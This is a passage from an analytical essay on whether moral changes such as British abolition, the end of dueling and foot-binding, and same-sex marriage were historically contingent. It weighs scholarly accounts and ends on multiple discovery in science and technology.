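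Britain also spent sixty years trying to stop other countries' slave trades. Kaufmann and Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, call this the most expensive international moral effort in modern history. They estimate that Britain lost about 5,000 lives and an average of 1.78% of national income a year from 1808 to 1867 through its whole antislavery policy. Naval patrols, courts and diplomacy cost only about 0.05% of national income. Most of the rest was lost business, so the total depends on a guess about how that business would otherwise have done.

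Even so, it's hard to explain the policy as disguised self-interest. Britain's share of world sugar production fell from 55% in 1805 to 15% in 1850, while its competitors kept importing slaves. According to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), Gwee and Tan studied parliamentary votes on ending the patrols and found that members supported the patrols mainly for ideological reasons.

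### Brown's argument

In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, Brown argues that people did not lack moral insight about slavery. Almost every ethical tradition, he says, has described it as in some way against nature, and people found ways to live with it anyway. He compares this to eating meat, which he considers unethical and does regularly. Natural rights had been a familiar idea for centuries without producing an antislavery movement. He thinks some people finally acted because of an unusual combination of circumstances: a dissenting community on the edge of the plantation world, an imperial crisis that made slavery useful as an accusation, and a set of people looking for a cause. He thinks every abolitionist except Benezet had some other purpose that mattered at least as much. Evangelicals wanted to convert the slaves, and Clarkson wanted to make a name for himself.

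Brown thinks the least likely step was the formation of an antislavery movement. Once slavery had become a regular subject of politics, its end was far more likely, because campaigners could lose for decades and try again whenever the government changed. Their two big opportunities, in 1806 and 1832, arose for reasons that had almost nothing to do with slavery. Brown considers Clarkson essential to the movement that emerged, but says Britain might still have had a different one if Clarkson had died of smallpox at six.

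Brown also denies that slavery was dying out by itself. It was profitable and growing, and he knows of no slaveholding society in the Americas that gave it up because it had become unprofitable. This is good evidence about the Americas, but the pattern doesn't hold everywhere. Slaves made up about a tenth of the people recorded in England's Domesday Book of 1086. By around 1200, slavery there had largely disappeared without an abolition movement, as lords came to rely on serfs. Economic change can evidently end slavery in one place, but it didn't stop the English from taking slavery up again overseas four centuries later.

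Brown told 80,000 Hours that without the abolitionist movement, slavery could have lasted into the early twentieth century, and in the other interview he says well into it. Abolition would then have come several decades later, or perhaps a century or more, rather than never. Brown is not entirely consistent about the odds. He told 80,000 Hours that the changes of the nineteenth century were very unlikely, but in *Making Sense of Moral Change* he says only that today's consensus against slavery wasn't inevitable, and that he isn't calling it unlikely or highly contingent. MacAskill's estimate of even odds on abolition is his own extrapolation.

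### Economic interest and industry

The classic rival account is Eric Williams's *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944). Williams argued that profits from slavery helped pay for Britain's early industry, which then outgrew the sugar colonies. Those colonies needed protected markets and subsidies, while newer producers such as Brazil and Saint-Domingue (now Haiti) were supplying the world with sugar. Manufacturers came to see the old system as an obstacle. On this view, the abolitionists won because powerful people no longer needed the system that abolitionists were attacking.

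Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that Britain had abolished the slave trade against its own economic interest. Kaufmann and Pape draw on his figures and others. British ships carried 52% of the slaves taken across the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805, and their share was rising. The West Indies' share of Britain's overseas trade peaked at 21% in 1803–07, just as Parliament was ending the slave trade. Most historians now accept that the sugar colonies were not in decline.

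But Williams's argument could still hold in a weaker form. A business can grow while the rest of the economy grows faster, so that fewer and fewer powerful people have a stake in it. Figueroa and Fouka tested this idea by comparing petitions from 9,134 parishes. Industrial places differ from others in many ways, so they used coal deposits and the sites of fifteenth-century water mills to predict where industry would grow. The parishes where they predicted more industry petitioned more. The signatories they could identify on Manchester's 1806 petition included 7.8% of the town's manufacturers but only 0.5% of its textile workers. In 1833, members of Parliament with industrial interests were 36 percentage points more likely than others to vote with the antislavery side at least once. The gap was still 27 points after allowing for party, religion, slave ownership and other differences.

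Figueroa and Fouka found little sign that industrialists in Parliament expected to profit from abolition. Views on free trade didn't explain the votes, and textile manufacturers voted like other industrialists. Only one manufacturer in Parliament had links to plantations. Industrialists also talked more about harm and fairness than other members did, even when the subject wasn't slavery. On this account, industrialization gave power to people who already disliked slavery and had little to lose from abolition.

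This is the best evidence that abolition had deep causes, since any country that industrialized might produce a similar class. But it compares parishes in a country that already had a movement, so it can show who joined but not whether anyone would have started one. Among prominent men, being a Quaker predicted membership of the 1787 society more strongly than being a manufacturer did. The movement may have started because of the Quakers and the American Revolution, and later won because of industry.

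In a related theory about free labour, the historian David Brion Davis argued that industrialists condemned slavery as the opposite of wage labour, on which their own rise depended. A modern version adds that skilled work is hard to extract by force. Brown calls it wishful thinking to believe that people would therefore have given up the legal power to own others. Roman slaves worked as bureaucrats, and rulers have raised armies from captive boys. He says the typical slave in history was a girl or a child rather than a strong man. Machines might make slaves less useful in the fields without removing the demand for servants, soldiers or sexual victims.

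### Wealth, votes and ideas

Rob Wiblin put a version of modernization theory to Brown, suggesting that richer and better educated societies might have turned against slavery eventually. He cited the World Values Survey, which polls people in many countries. Brown gave this argument no weight. The wealthiest nations of eighteenth-century Europe were deeply committed to slavery, Rome was rich and had many slaves, and Britain, France and Germany later used their wealth to conquer colonies.

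These examples show that wealth doesn't guarantee humane values. But Rome had neither mass education nor industrial work, so the examples leave open whether those tend to produce such values. The Dutch may be a better example for Brown, because they were rich, commercial and Protestant, yet their antislavery movement was weak and they kept slavery in their Caribbean colonies until 1863.

Brown is more sympathetic to an argument about democracy. Economic growth brought people into politics who were rich enough to take part but not rich enough to own slaves, and many of them resented slave owners. The wider franchise of 1832 helped produce a Parliament willing to end slavery, and France abolished it for good after the revolution of 1848. But the United States kept slavery for decades while most white men could vote. A voter in Nottingham could easily oppose slavery because he owned no slaves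 and knew nobody who did.

Religious and philosophical ideas mattered too. Montesquieu and other writers attacked the legal basis of slavery, and critics came to ridicule the old fiction that slaves were prisoners spared in a just war. Evangelicals resented planters who kept missionaries away from their slaves. Brown takes the new ideas more seriously now than when he wrote his book. He told 80,000 Hours that without the Quakers, the evangelicals might have provided a different route to abolition. This weakens the case for contingency, because an outcome that can come about in several ways is more likely than any one of them. But Brown doubts that Christianity was enough by itself. Christian theologians defended slavery for about 1,500 years, and the Jesuits were the largest corporate slaveholders in the Americas.

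### Resistance by the enslaved

Enslaved people resisted wherever there was slavery, by running away, founding settlements of fugitives and rebelling. Their resistance was the most predictable of the forces against slavery, but for most of history it didn't end the institution. The great exception was the uprising that began in August 1791 in Saint-Domingue, the richest slave colony in the Americas. Two years later, with Britain and Spain at war with France, French commissioners in the colony proclaimed emancipation, partly to win the rebels' support. The government in Paris extended it to all French colonies in 1794. Napoleon later tried to restore slavery, but the former slaves and their allies defeated his army and declared the independence of Haiti in 1804.

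Haiti is a clear exception to Brown's claim that no country abolished slavery independently of Britain's example or force. British troops had invaded the colony and tried to preserve slavery there. But the Haitian Revolution was also helped by lucky circumstances, since the French Revolution had divided the colony's free population and the war made rival empires compete for the rebels' help.

The Haitian Revolution's effect on Britain is harder to judge. It frightened many members of Parliament in the 1790s, but it also crippled Britain's main rival in sugar and made it look dangerous to import more Africans. A revolt by tens of thousands of slaves in Jamaica over Christmas 1831 added to the pressure for emancipation. In *Abolition*, Schmon goes further and traces the concept of abolition itself to British and French solidarity with Caribbean uprisings. That is hard to reconcile with the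 abolitionists Brown describes, who rarely asked enslaved people what they wanted. If revolts were going to keep growing whatever the British thought, slavery was under threat anyway. But Cuba, Brazil and the American South kept it for more than half a century after Haiti's independence.

### Looking for separate origins

If slavery was likely to end anyway, we might expect societies with no connection to British antislavery to have turned against it too, and several did restrict it.

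| Place and date | Measure | Aimed at slavery as such? | Separate from British antislavery? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, 9 CE | Ban on buying and selling slaves, repealed within a few years | Partly | Yes |
| Japan, from 1587 | Bans on selling Japanese people abroad and on trading in people | No | Yes |
| Northern American states, 1777–1804 | Immediate or gradual abolition | Yes, within each state | No, Quakers and the Revolution shaped both |
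| Denmark, 1792 | Ban on the Atlantic slave trade from 1803 | No | Partly, since officials followed the British debate |
| France, 1794 | Abolition in the colonies, reversed in 1802 | Yes | Largely, since the Haitian rebels forced the issue |

When the Chinese emperor Wang Mang banned the slave trade, he complained that traders kept people in pens like cattle, a moral objection that an abolitionist could have made. But he left ownership legal and soon dropped the ban. The Japanese ruler Toyotomi Hideyoshi objected mainly to foreigners carrying off his subjects, and his armies later enslaved large numbers of Koreans. Brown describes Muslim reformers in West Africa who similarly tried to stop the sale of Muslims to Christians but accepted the enslavement of unbelievers.

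The northern states are the hardest to classify. Vermont, Pennsylvania and Massachusetts all acted against slavery before the London committee existed, so they weren't following Britain. They still don't count as separate cases, because the same Quaker network and political quarrel lay behind both the British and American movements. Brown thinks, though, that Massachusetts might well have outlawed slaveholding even without the Revolution.

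The end of serfdom suggests that abolition was less contingent. Prussia began to abolish serfdom in 1807 and Russia freed more than 20 million privately owned serfs in 1861, in both cases after military defeats and without a mass movement like Britain's. Serfs had more rights than plantation slaves in most places, but Russian landowners could buy and sell them. Legal bondage in general, as opposed to slavery in particular, therefore ended in several ways, but all of them occurred in Europe and its colonies within about a century, so they are hardly independent of each other. The moral objection to slavery and partial bans on it arose repeatedly, but a mass movement against slavery everywhere, by people who weren't slaves, seems to have arisen only once.

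### Forced labour after abolition

Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, both industrial powers, brought forced labour back on a huge scale in the twentieth century. By 1944 foreigners made up roughly a quarter of Germany's workforce, and most of them were prisoners of war or civilians the Germans had taken by force. About 18 million people passed through the Soviet Union's labour camps and colonies between 1930 and 1953. Neither technology nor mass education prevented this, even in Germany, which was among the best-educated countries in the world.

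The Nazi and Soviet cases are strong evidence that industrial societies can use forced labour, but weaker evidence that legal slavery would have survived. Neither government restored private ownership of people, and neither system lasted more than a few decades. The Nazi system ended only because Germany lost the war. Stalin's successors dismantled much of theirs themselves, partly because the camps were expensive and prisoners were increasingly rebelling, which gives some support to the view that forced labour fits badly with a modern economy.

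### MacAskill's critics

Schliesser (2022), in *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)*, objects that MacAskill celebrates Benjamin Lay, an eccentric Quaker who staged protests against slaveholders, but never mentions Abraham Lincoln or Toussaint Louverture, the most famous leader of the Haitian Revolution. In his view, MacAskill credits moral change with what revolution, war and payments to slave owners achieved. He adds that MacAskill overlooks the many cultures that did not practice slavery.

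MacAskill explains in the book that he is interested in the surprising parts of the story, and slave resistance isn't surprising. That is reasonable for explaining why people who benefited from slavery attacked it, but it's a mistake when asking whether slavery would have lasted, because predictable opposition would also arise if history had gone differently. Leaving out resistance makes the end of slavery look more contingent than it was. Brown said on the Revolution 250 Podcast's *Moral Capital* episode that his own book covers an important but narrow part of a much broader subject.

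*What We Owe the Past*, an essay in the journal *Logos*, accuses MacAskill of dismissing Williams without engaging with him. It points out that MacAskill cites the historian Robin Blackburn against Williams, although Blackburn described his own findings as consistent with a strong version of Williams's thesis. This objection may matter less than it seems, since one can agree with Williams that slavery helped finance industry and still reject his explanation of abolition.

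The essay's other, stronger objection is that MacAskill doesn't mention that Lay opposed slavery as part of a rejection of the whole commercial order. Britain eventually adopted Lay's view of slavery but not his view of the market. This pattern would be expected if economic conditions helped determine which of a reformer's ideas succeeded, and it makes the outcome look less dependent on the reformer.

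As Wyman-McCarthy notes, almost all current scholarship at least implies that mass opposition to slavery wasn't inevitable, which supports MacAskill on that point. But an event can be 95% likely without being inevitable.

### How much one case can settle

Brown told 80,000 Hours that claims about what would have happened without the movement "can't be proved or disproved". A close study of one case can still refute particular arguments, such as the one that planters were about to give up slavery as unprofitable, and identify the steps at which things might have gone differently. It can't show how likely each alternative was, because we can observe only one course of history.

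A rough calculation shows how much the assumed rate of abolition movements matters. Suppose that people had kept slaves for 4,500 years of recorded history before 1787 and that one abolition movement arose in that time. If the rate had always been about one every 4,500 years and the British movement had failed to form, there would be a 95% chance that no other had arisen by now. If printing, petitions and industry had raised the rate to one every 50 years, that chance would be under 1%. The history of British abolition is compatible with both assumptions.

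The same problem affects the comparison with technology. Brown told 80,000 Hours that he finds industrial development less surprising than the end of slavery. He calls the antislavery movement contingent mainly because it had no precedent, had no parallel elsewhere at the time, and needed very particular circumstances. All of this is arguably true of the Industrial Revolution, which began in the same country in the same period and also spread largely by imitation and conquest. If industry was coming anyway because its causes had been building up for centuries, the same may be true of abolition.

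Even if an abolitionist movement arose only once every 4,500 years on average, the chance that none would arise in 100,000 years is far below one in a million, so a permanent effect still depends on lock-in.

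## The end of dueling, foot-binding and bans on same-sex marriage

The campaign against slavery took nearly two centuries to get it outlawed in every country, but some moral changes have been much faster. British gentlemen gave up dueling in about a generation, some Chinese villages gave up foot-binding in about twenty years, and support for same-sex marriage in the United States rose from 27% to 71% between 1996 and 2022.

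People who think moral change is contingent can take this speed as a sign that a few campaigners ended a norm that would otherwise have lasted. Their opponents can reply that a norm doesn't end so fast unless the reasons for following it have already gone. One way to choose between these readings is to ask the same questions about each case.

| | Dueling in Britain | Foot-binding in China | Bans on same-sex marriage |
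|---|---|---|---|
| How long had people objected? | About 300 years | Several centuries | About 30 years before the first country changed its law |
| How fast did it fall? | Roughly 1820s to 1850s | About 20 years in one well-studied area, 50 nationwide | 39 countries in 25 years, but most have not changed |
| What had just changed? | Middle-class voters and newspapers had gained influence | China had lost wars, and factory yarn was replacing homespun | Many countries had stopped punishing gay sex, and more gay people lived openly |
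| Did it end separately elsewhere? | Yes, decades later, but within a shared European culture | In Taiwan, under Japanese rule | Hardly, since countries influenced one another |

### Dueling

A duel was a prearranged fight, with agreed weapons and rules, in which a gentleman answered an insult. The Catholic Church condemned dueling at the Council of Trent in 1563, and James I issued a proclamation against it in 1614. English law treated killing a man in a duel as murder, though juries seldom convicted. Gentlemen fought anyway. As late as 1829 the Duke of Wellington, then prime minister, fought the Earl of Winchilsea with pistols in a quarrel over Catholic emancipation. But the last fatal duel between Englishmen in England took place in 1845, and soon afterwards issuing a challenge was more likely to make a man look ridiculous than brave.

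The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah gives the best-known explanation in *The Honor Code* (2010), which also covers foot-binding and the Atlantic slave trade. According to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *How to stamp out evil*, he argues that the successful campaigns in these cases appealed to honour rather than to right and wrong. Appiah told Big Think that honour is "an entitlement to respect that's governed by some code or other". In his account, people may keep up a practice they know is wrong because it brings them respect, and they stop when it starts to bring them contempt.

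On this account, dueling in Britain enforced the code of a small class whose opinion alone mattered. As politics became more democratic, other people felt entitled to respect too, and the public grew less sympathetic to dueling. According to Kirkus Reviews, Appiah thinks the "kiss of death" came when a few men who weren't aristocrats began fighting duels, because a duel then no longer marked a man as a gentleman.

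According to The Independent's review of *The Honour Code*, honour and shame can turn private moral feelings into public reform, but shifts in class and international power drove the moral revolutions Appiah describes. If that's right, the end of dueling was about as likely as the rise of the middle class.

But France and Germany also had rising middle classes, and dueling lasted there until the First World War. French journalists and politicians took it up in the late nineteenth century, fighting hundreds of duels a year, mostly with swords and with few deaths. German students, officials and reserve officers fought too, and an officer who refused a challenge could lose his commission. So the spread of dueling beyond the aristocracy, which Appiah thinks ended it in Britain, seems to have revived it in France and Germany. In the American South, planters, politicians and newspaper editors fought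 duels until the Civil War, and a few continued into the 1880s.

Economists have offered a different explanation, in which duels helped people judge whom to trust. Douglas Allen and Clyde Reed (2006), in *The Duel of Honor*, argue that dueling served as a test when governments filled posts through patronage. Suppose a man who has spent years building connections would lose 20 if his peers shunned him, a man who hasn't would lose 5, and either would count the risk of death as a loss of 10. Only the well-connected man will accept a challenge, so a man who refuses reveals that he lacks connections. If the government then starts appointing people by examination, connections might be worth only 8. Neither man will fight, so refusing no longer distinguishes them. Christopher Kingston and Robert Wright (2010), in *The Deadliest of Games*, apply a similar idea to credit in the American South, where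 a man's ability to borrow depended heavily on his reputation.

If these accounts are right, dueling should disappear wherever impersonal institutions replace patronage and personal credit. The dates fit only loosely. Britain didn't introduce competitive civil service examinations until 1855 and sold army commissions until 1871, by which time its gentlemen had stopped dueling. Prussia began examining candidates for its higher civil service in the 1770s, but Prussians kept dueling for well over a century afterward. The explanation based on personal credit fits better in the American South, where war and emancipation ruined the planters' old way of doing business.

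The timing of dueling's end therefore looks contingent, since it varied by as much as seventy years among countries with quite similar economies. The outcome does not look contingent, because these societies all gave up dueling despite different politics and circumstances, and none has revived it. They shared a European code of honour, so they are not fully independent cases, but no single British accident can explain why all of them stopped.

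### Foot-binding as a marriage convention

A Chinese mother who bound her daughter's feet usually started when the girl was between five and eight. She bent the four smaller toes under the sole and kept the foot tightly wrapped day and night to produce a pointed foot about four inches long. *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (Mackie, 1996) cites an estimate that perhaps a tenth of girls did not survive. The first unambiguous record of the practice dates from the eleventh century. By 1835 it affected between half and four-fifths of women, depending on the place.

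Foot-binding survived two centuries of disapproval from China's Manchu rulers, who didn't practice it themselves. Mackie describes a ban in 1665 that failed despite frightening penalties, and another failed edict in 1847. *How moral progress happens* (rosehadshar 2022) gives a milder version, in which officials withdrew a proposed ban in 1664 and an emperor condemned the practice in 1838 but didn't enforce anything.

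The most famous evidence of foot-binding's collapse comes from Tinghsien, a conservative rural area about 125 miles south of Beijing, where the American sociologist Sidney Gamble surveyed families. Big Think's *How to Change Society* reports that 99% of the women born before 1890 had bound feet, but none of those born after 1919 did. Mackie adds a figure of 94% for 1899. He presents the numbers as shares of the population in each year, but they are shares of the women born at those times, so the decisions to bind came somewhat later. Nearly all mothers of girls born in 1899 still chose binding around 1905, but by the mid-1920s no mothers did.

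Mackie, a political scientist, explains why foot-binding lasted so long and ended so suddenly by treating it as a convention of the marriage market. Parents bound their daughters' feet because they thought no respectable family would accept an unbound bride. Even parents who hated the practice had to follow it as long as others did. An order from the emperor didn't change what families expected their neighbours to do.

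Mackie thinks the pledge was the reformers' most important idea. Missionaries founded the first society against foot-binding in 1874. Its members promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet, so girls with unbound feet would have men to marry. Chinese reformers set up a similar society in 1897 that eventually had 300,000 members. The campaigners also told people that the rest of the world didn't bind feet, and explained the advantages of natural feet.

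Mackie uses a diagram to show how these tactics work together, and an invented example can illustrate it with numbers. Suppose there are 100 families. If x of them have stopped binding, a family that binds has a payoff of 10 + 0.1x and a family that doesn't has a payoff of 4 + 0.2x. When everyone binds, the payoff of the first family to stop falls from 10 to 4. But if 30 families stop together, each gets 10, so any larger group is better off than before. Its members would still gain by secretly going back to binding, so it matters that they pledged in public and would lose face by breaking their word. Once 60 families have stopped, not binding is the better choice for everybody, and the rest stop without any pledge.

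Suppose the campaigners then persuade people that binding is worth 2 less than they thought and natural feet 2 more. The tipping point falls from 60 families to 20. The 30 families that have already pledged are now more than enough, so the rest of the village stops binding too.

This explains a sudden collapse very well. It also makes the timing depend heavily on whether anyone organizes the first 30 families. But Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips (2018), in *Economic correlates of footbinding*, challenge Mackie's starting point, citing earlier research that found that, for most rural women in the early twentieth century, bound feet made no significant difference to whether they married or married into a better-off household. Mackie could answer that parents act on what they expect, even if they are wrong, and that a convention already breaking down should stop affecting marriages. He would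 have more trouble explaining why many women still believed that binding improved a girl's prospects after their families had stopped doing it.

### Factory yarn and girls' hands

In *Bound Feet, Young Hands*, the anthropologists Bossen and Gates (2017) say they think parents bound their daughters' feet mainly to keep them at work, because a girl who couldn't run about would sit and spin. Girls started spinning at about six or seven, roughly the age when their feet were bound. Bossen told CNN (2017) that the practice died out only when manufactured cloth and foreign imports made this handwork worthless.

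*Bound Feet, Young Hands*, by Bossen and Gates, tests the idea using the memories of about 1,800 elderly women from villages in eight provinces. The women described the work they did before marriage, their own foot-binding and the feet of their older female relatives. According to rosehadshar, the odds that a girl had bound feet were 2.144 times as high if she did handwork for income. New binding also continued for about five years longer among girls who earned money from textiles than among other girls.

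Odds can make a difference look bigger than it is. If half of the girls without paid handwork had bound feet, odds 2.144 times as high would mean that about 68% of the girls with paid handwork did. So even if every girl in a village lost her paid work, this difference alone would predict a fall only from 68% to 50%. It can't explain a fall to zero unless families also copied one another or the disappearance of handwork affected girls who hadn't been earning.

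Bossen and Gates also didn't control for other differences between the girls. Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips did, using surveys of 7,683 women in 30 inland counties that overlap with Bossen and Gates's data. They controlled for birth year, family wealth, education, field work and other factors, and still found a correlation between commercial handicrafts and binding. But rosehadshar points out that the relationship was much weaker. Across China, girls who did such work were 1.24 times as likely to have had bound feet, and in Sichuan the figure was only 1.05, compared with 2.519 in Bossen and Gates's analysis. Bound girls also didn't produce more yarn each day, which is surprising if parents bound their feet to make them produce it.

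The same surveys give little support to the idea that the government ended foot-binding. About two-thirds of the women who answered the question had heard of a ban when they were girls, but those who had were no less likely to have had their feet bound. What a girl knew is only a rough guide to what her parents knew. Still, almost none of the women's mothers had any schooling, so pamphlets and urban meetings are very unlikely to have reached them directly.

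John Shepherd argues instead, in *Footbinding as Fashion* (2019), that binding was an arbitrary mark of status. In his data from Hebei, the province that contains Tinghsien, binding isn't correlated with commercial handwork. rosehadshar considers these data too coarse to refute the labour theory, and finds Appiah's chapter on foot-binding less useful because it ignores economics and treats the legal ban as the end of the practice.

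Mackie's theory and the labour theory are more compatible than their proponents suggest. In the invented village, suppose that part of the 10 a family gets from binding when everyone else binds is income from spinning. If factory yarn reduces the 10 to 6, the tipping point falls from 60 families to 20, just as it did when the campaigners changed people's minds. If factory yarn reduces it to 3, the first family to stop binding gains immediately, and the practice collapses without any campaign.

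The campaign probably mattered more in the cities, where binding declined in the 1900s and 1910s. The campaign's first societies formed before foreign yarn arrived in quantity, and machines still spun only about a quarter of China's yarn in 1911. In the countryside, binding became a minority practice in the 1920s and 1930s, when homespun was losing its market. After about a week of reading secondary sources, rosehadshar concluded that campaigners sped up the urban decline by years or possibly decades, but that economic change had made it almost inevitable that binding would end in the first half of the century.

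Taiwan, a Japanese colony from 1895, is a partly separate case. *What led to the demise of foot binding* puts the share of adult women with bound feet there at 68% in 1905 and 11% in 1920. New generations can't replace old ones that fast, so many grown women must have unbound their feet. Early colonial campaigns had discouraged parents from binding girls' feet but hadn't led many grown women to unbind their own. The government banned binding in 1915, and Nora Cheng, Elliott Fan and Tsong-Min Wu (2022), in *Sweet Unbinding*, trace part of the change to sugar cane, which gave women paid work in the fields. Binding still ended in Taiwan within a generation, under a different government and with a different crop involved.

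But all these forces came from abroad. Foreign missionaries started the campaign, foreign armies humiliated China's rulers into reform, and foreign factories undercut Chinese spinners. rosehadshar thinks an isolated China would have kept binding feet for decades longer, until it had its own industrial revolution or some unforeseeable cultural change. So the timing was contingent on when the outside world industrialized, but the end of foot-binding itself looks much less contingent, because factory owners would eventually have preferred workers who could stand comfortably all day.

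The origin of foot-binding supports MacAskill better than its end does. Many societies with similar economies never practised it. Mackie mentions a tradition that it began with a tenth-century ruler's favourite dancer, whom others imitated until women were ashamed of natural feet. If this is roughly true, a court fashion shaped the lives of most women in the world's largest country for centuries. But Mackie thinks that rulers with thousands of wives and concubines were likely to impose some painful means of controlling them, and that families lower down would copy it. He sees infibulation, the cutting and sewing of girls' genitals in parts of Africa, as another product of the same pressures. On that view, only the form that the control of women took was an accident.

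### Same-sex marriage

The exclusion of same-sex couples from marriage was far older than the duel, but it had met much less criticism. Few people anywhere demanded same-sex marriage before the 1970s. The Netherlands legalized it in 2001, followed by Belgium in 2003 and Canada and Spain in 2005. Equaldex's *Same-sex marriage* now lists 39 countries where it is legal: 22 in Europe, 11 in the Americas, three in Asia, two in Oceania and one in Africa (South Africa).

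Nepal is the latest country to legalize same-sex marriage. *Nepal* (Ellerton, 2026) traces the change from a 2007 court ruling against discrimination, through a new constitution in 2015, to the Supreme Court's binding order of June 18, 2026. Pew Research Center had already counted Nepal from 2024, but *Nepal becomes 1st country in South Asia to legalize same-sex marriage* (Samson, 2026) explains that the earlier registrations were provisional and didn't carry full legal protection. Bolivia is not on Equaldex's list, although a couple married there in August 2026. *One lesbian couple's winding path to marriage leads to a historic first* (Flores and Debre, 2026) quotes their lawyer as saying, "We believe change is inevitable," but reports that the court's decision applies only to the couple and that the constitution still defines marriage as the union of a man and a woman.

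The geography of same-sex marriage gives some reason to doubt that. Most of these 39 countries share a legal and cultural tradition, and their campaigners borrow from each other, so these are far from 39 separate discoveries. Wealth and education don't explain the pattern by themselves, since Nepal has same-sex marriage and Japan and South Korea don't.

Some countries have moved the other way. Equaldex dates Tuvalu's ban on same-sex marriage to 2023 and Vanuatu's to 2024. Bermuda, a British territory, allowed same-sex marriages after a court ruling in 2017, but its legislature then voted to stop them, and its highest court of appeal upheld the ban in 2022. Uganda introduced the death penalty for some homosexual acts in 2023, and Iraq made same-sex relations punishable by up to 15 years in prison in 2024. But the countries that legalized same-sex marriage nationally in the first wave, from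 the Netherlands to the United States, all still have it.

The longest record of public opinion comes from the United States. Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) gives the following figures for support for legal same-sex marriage:

| | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 27% | – | – |
| 2022 | 71% | 55% | 87% |
| 2026 | 65% | 37% | 87% |

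A poll of about 1,000 people has a margin of error of about four points, and the difference between two such polls has a margin of nearly six. The overall fall of six points is only just larger than chance might produce, but it is probably real because support has slipped every year since 2023. The Republican fall of 18 points is much too large to be noise. The gap between the parties is now 50 points, up from 47 in 2025, when The Advocate reported that it was the widest since Gallup began asking.

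It matters whether the long rise in support came from people changing their minds, which they can reverse, or from young supporters replacing older opponents, which is slow and fairly predictable. Dawn Michelle Baunach (2012), in *Changing Same-Sex Marriage Attitudes in America from 1988 Through 2010*, separated the two and found that changed minds accounted for most of the shift. A rough calculation supports this. A little under half of American adults in 2022 had been children, or not yet born, in 1996. If 80% of these newcomers supported same-sex marriage, then about 64% of the older group must have supported it too for the total to reach 71%, whereas only about 27% of adults had supported it in 1996.

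Generational replacement also can't explain most of the recent decline in Republican support for same-sex marriage, because the decline happened in four years. Some supporters may have left the party, but support didn't rise among Democrats and fell by six points among independents, so some people have probably changed their minds again.

Same-sex marriage remains legal nationwide even though public support for it has fallen. *Support for same-sex marriage hits lowest point in years* (Mulvihill and Thomson-Deveaux, 2026) reports that lawmakers in at least 11 states had recently introduced measures calling for a ban. Most made no progress, although Idaho's lower house asked the Supreme Court to undo its 2015 ruling that legalized same-sex marriage across the country. The court had turned away an appeal seeking the same thing the year before. More than 800,000 same-sex couples are now married,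 which gives many people a personal reason to defend the law.

The timing of legalization looks contingent, in that it could have come decades earlier or later. Spain legalized same-sex marriage in 2005, while Italy still has only civil unions. Taiwan legalized it in 2019, and Japan hasn't. The outcome may be contingent too, but it is too early to tell. In 2022 the trend toward legalization had seen hardly any setbacks, but four years later it looks less secure.

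### What speed can show

In the invented village, foot-binding collapses quickly whether campaigners organize 60 families or factory yarn makes it pointless for everyone. An observer who saw only the percentages from Tinghsien couldn't tell which had happened. Speed is evidence against explanations that rely only on slow processes, such as generational replacement, and it usually means that people were watching what others did, but it doesn't show how likely the initial cause was.

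Earlier failures are more informative. If foot-binding had depended for centuries on expectations that a small intervention could change, one of the Manchu edicts might have ended it. Their failure suggests that something else had changed by 1900. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the edicts threatened individual families and did nothing to find husbands for their daughters. Nobody seems to have tried the pledge before 1874, so we don't know whether it would have worked in 1665.

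Hopster (2022) suggests in *Future value change* that how likely a long-stable value is to remain stable may depend on whether it has survived diverse and critical questioning. Dueling and foot-binding fit this suggestion poorly. Both had survived centuries of criticism, including from kings, popes and emperors, and then vanished within a lifetime. People had evidently kept them up for reasons that the critics' arguments didn't address.

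Choosing cases because they were fast is also a problem. Mackie argued in 1996 that infibulation, a form of genital cutting, was the same kind of convention as foot-binding and that pledges would help to end it too. Campaigners have since organized public declarations against genital cutting in thousands of African villages, and the practice has declined in several countries. But UNICEF estimated in 2024 that more than 230 million living girls and women had undergone some form of it. If Mackie is right that the two customs have the same structure, that structure doesn't guarantee a rapid collapse even though it allows one, and China's economy or its reformers must explain why foot-binding ended faster.

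The speed of a technological change also doesn't by itself show that the change was contingent. Smartphones went from a novelty to a near-necessity in about a decade, faster than any of these moral changes, but few people conclude from this that smartphones might never have existed.

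## How often inventions are made independently

On February 14, 1876, Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office. If Bell had never been born, people would presumably still have had telephones. Multiple discovery, in which two or more people make the same invention or finding without copying one another, is the most popular evidence that technology would have turned out much the same whoever invented it. But examples show only that multiple discovery happens, and how often it happens depends greatly on which inventions one counts.

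### The early lists

The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published the most famous list of inventions and discoveries made independently in a 1922 article called *Are Inventions Inevitable?* It has 148 entries, including calculus (Newton and Leibniz), natural selection (Darwin and Wallace) and sunspots, which four people discovered in 1611. Ogburn and Thomas took their cases from histories of science and technology. They tried to leave out cases where one person had contributed much more than the other, and put question marks beside some of the doubtful names.

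Still, their standard was loose. Archimedes and Simon Stevin share the entry for the principle of hydrostatics, though they lived about 1,800 years apart and Stevin had studied Archimedes. The entry for the electric light lists three men from the 1830s and 1840s, but neither Thomas Edison nor Joseph Swan. Samuel Langley shares the entry for the flying machine with the Wright brothers, though his attempts to launch one with a pilot failed.

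In *Behavior Patterns of Scientists* (1970), the sociologist Robert Merton describes 264 multiple discoveries that he and Elinor Barber examined in detail. Scientists fought hard over who had been first in 92% of the cases from before 1700, but in only 33% of those from the first half of the twentieth century. Merton thought this was because scientists had come to expect others to be working on the same thing.

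*Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes Merton's boldest hypothesis, that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" and that only those made once need explaining. A scientist who learns that a rival has finished first usually drops the work, so most duplicates never reach the record. Henry Cavendish left many of his discoveries unpublished, and other people later made them again. These cases are good evidence because nobody could have copied him. But the general hypothesis is very hard to refute, because a duplicate counts as confirmation and the lack of one can be explained by saying that somebody gave up.

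Merton was more careful about claiming that discoveries are inevitable. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he points out that historians know who made a discovery but seldom know how many others tried and failed. He also warns that if funders paid only one team to work on each problem, a discovery might become "anything but inevitable", at least for a while.

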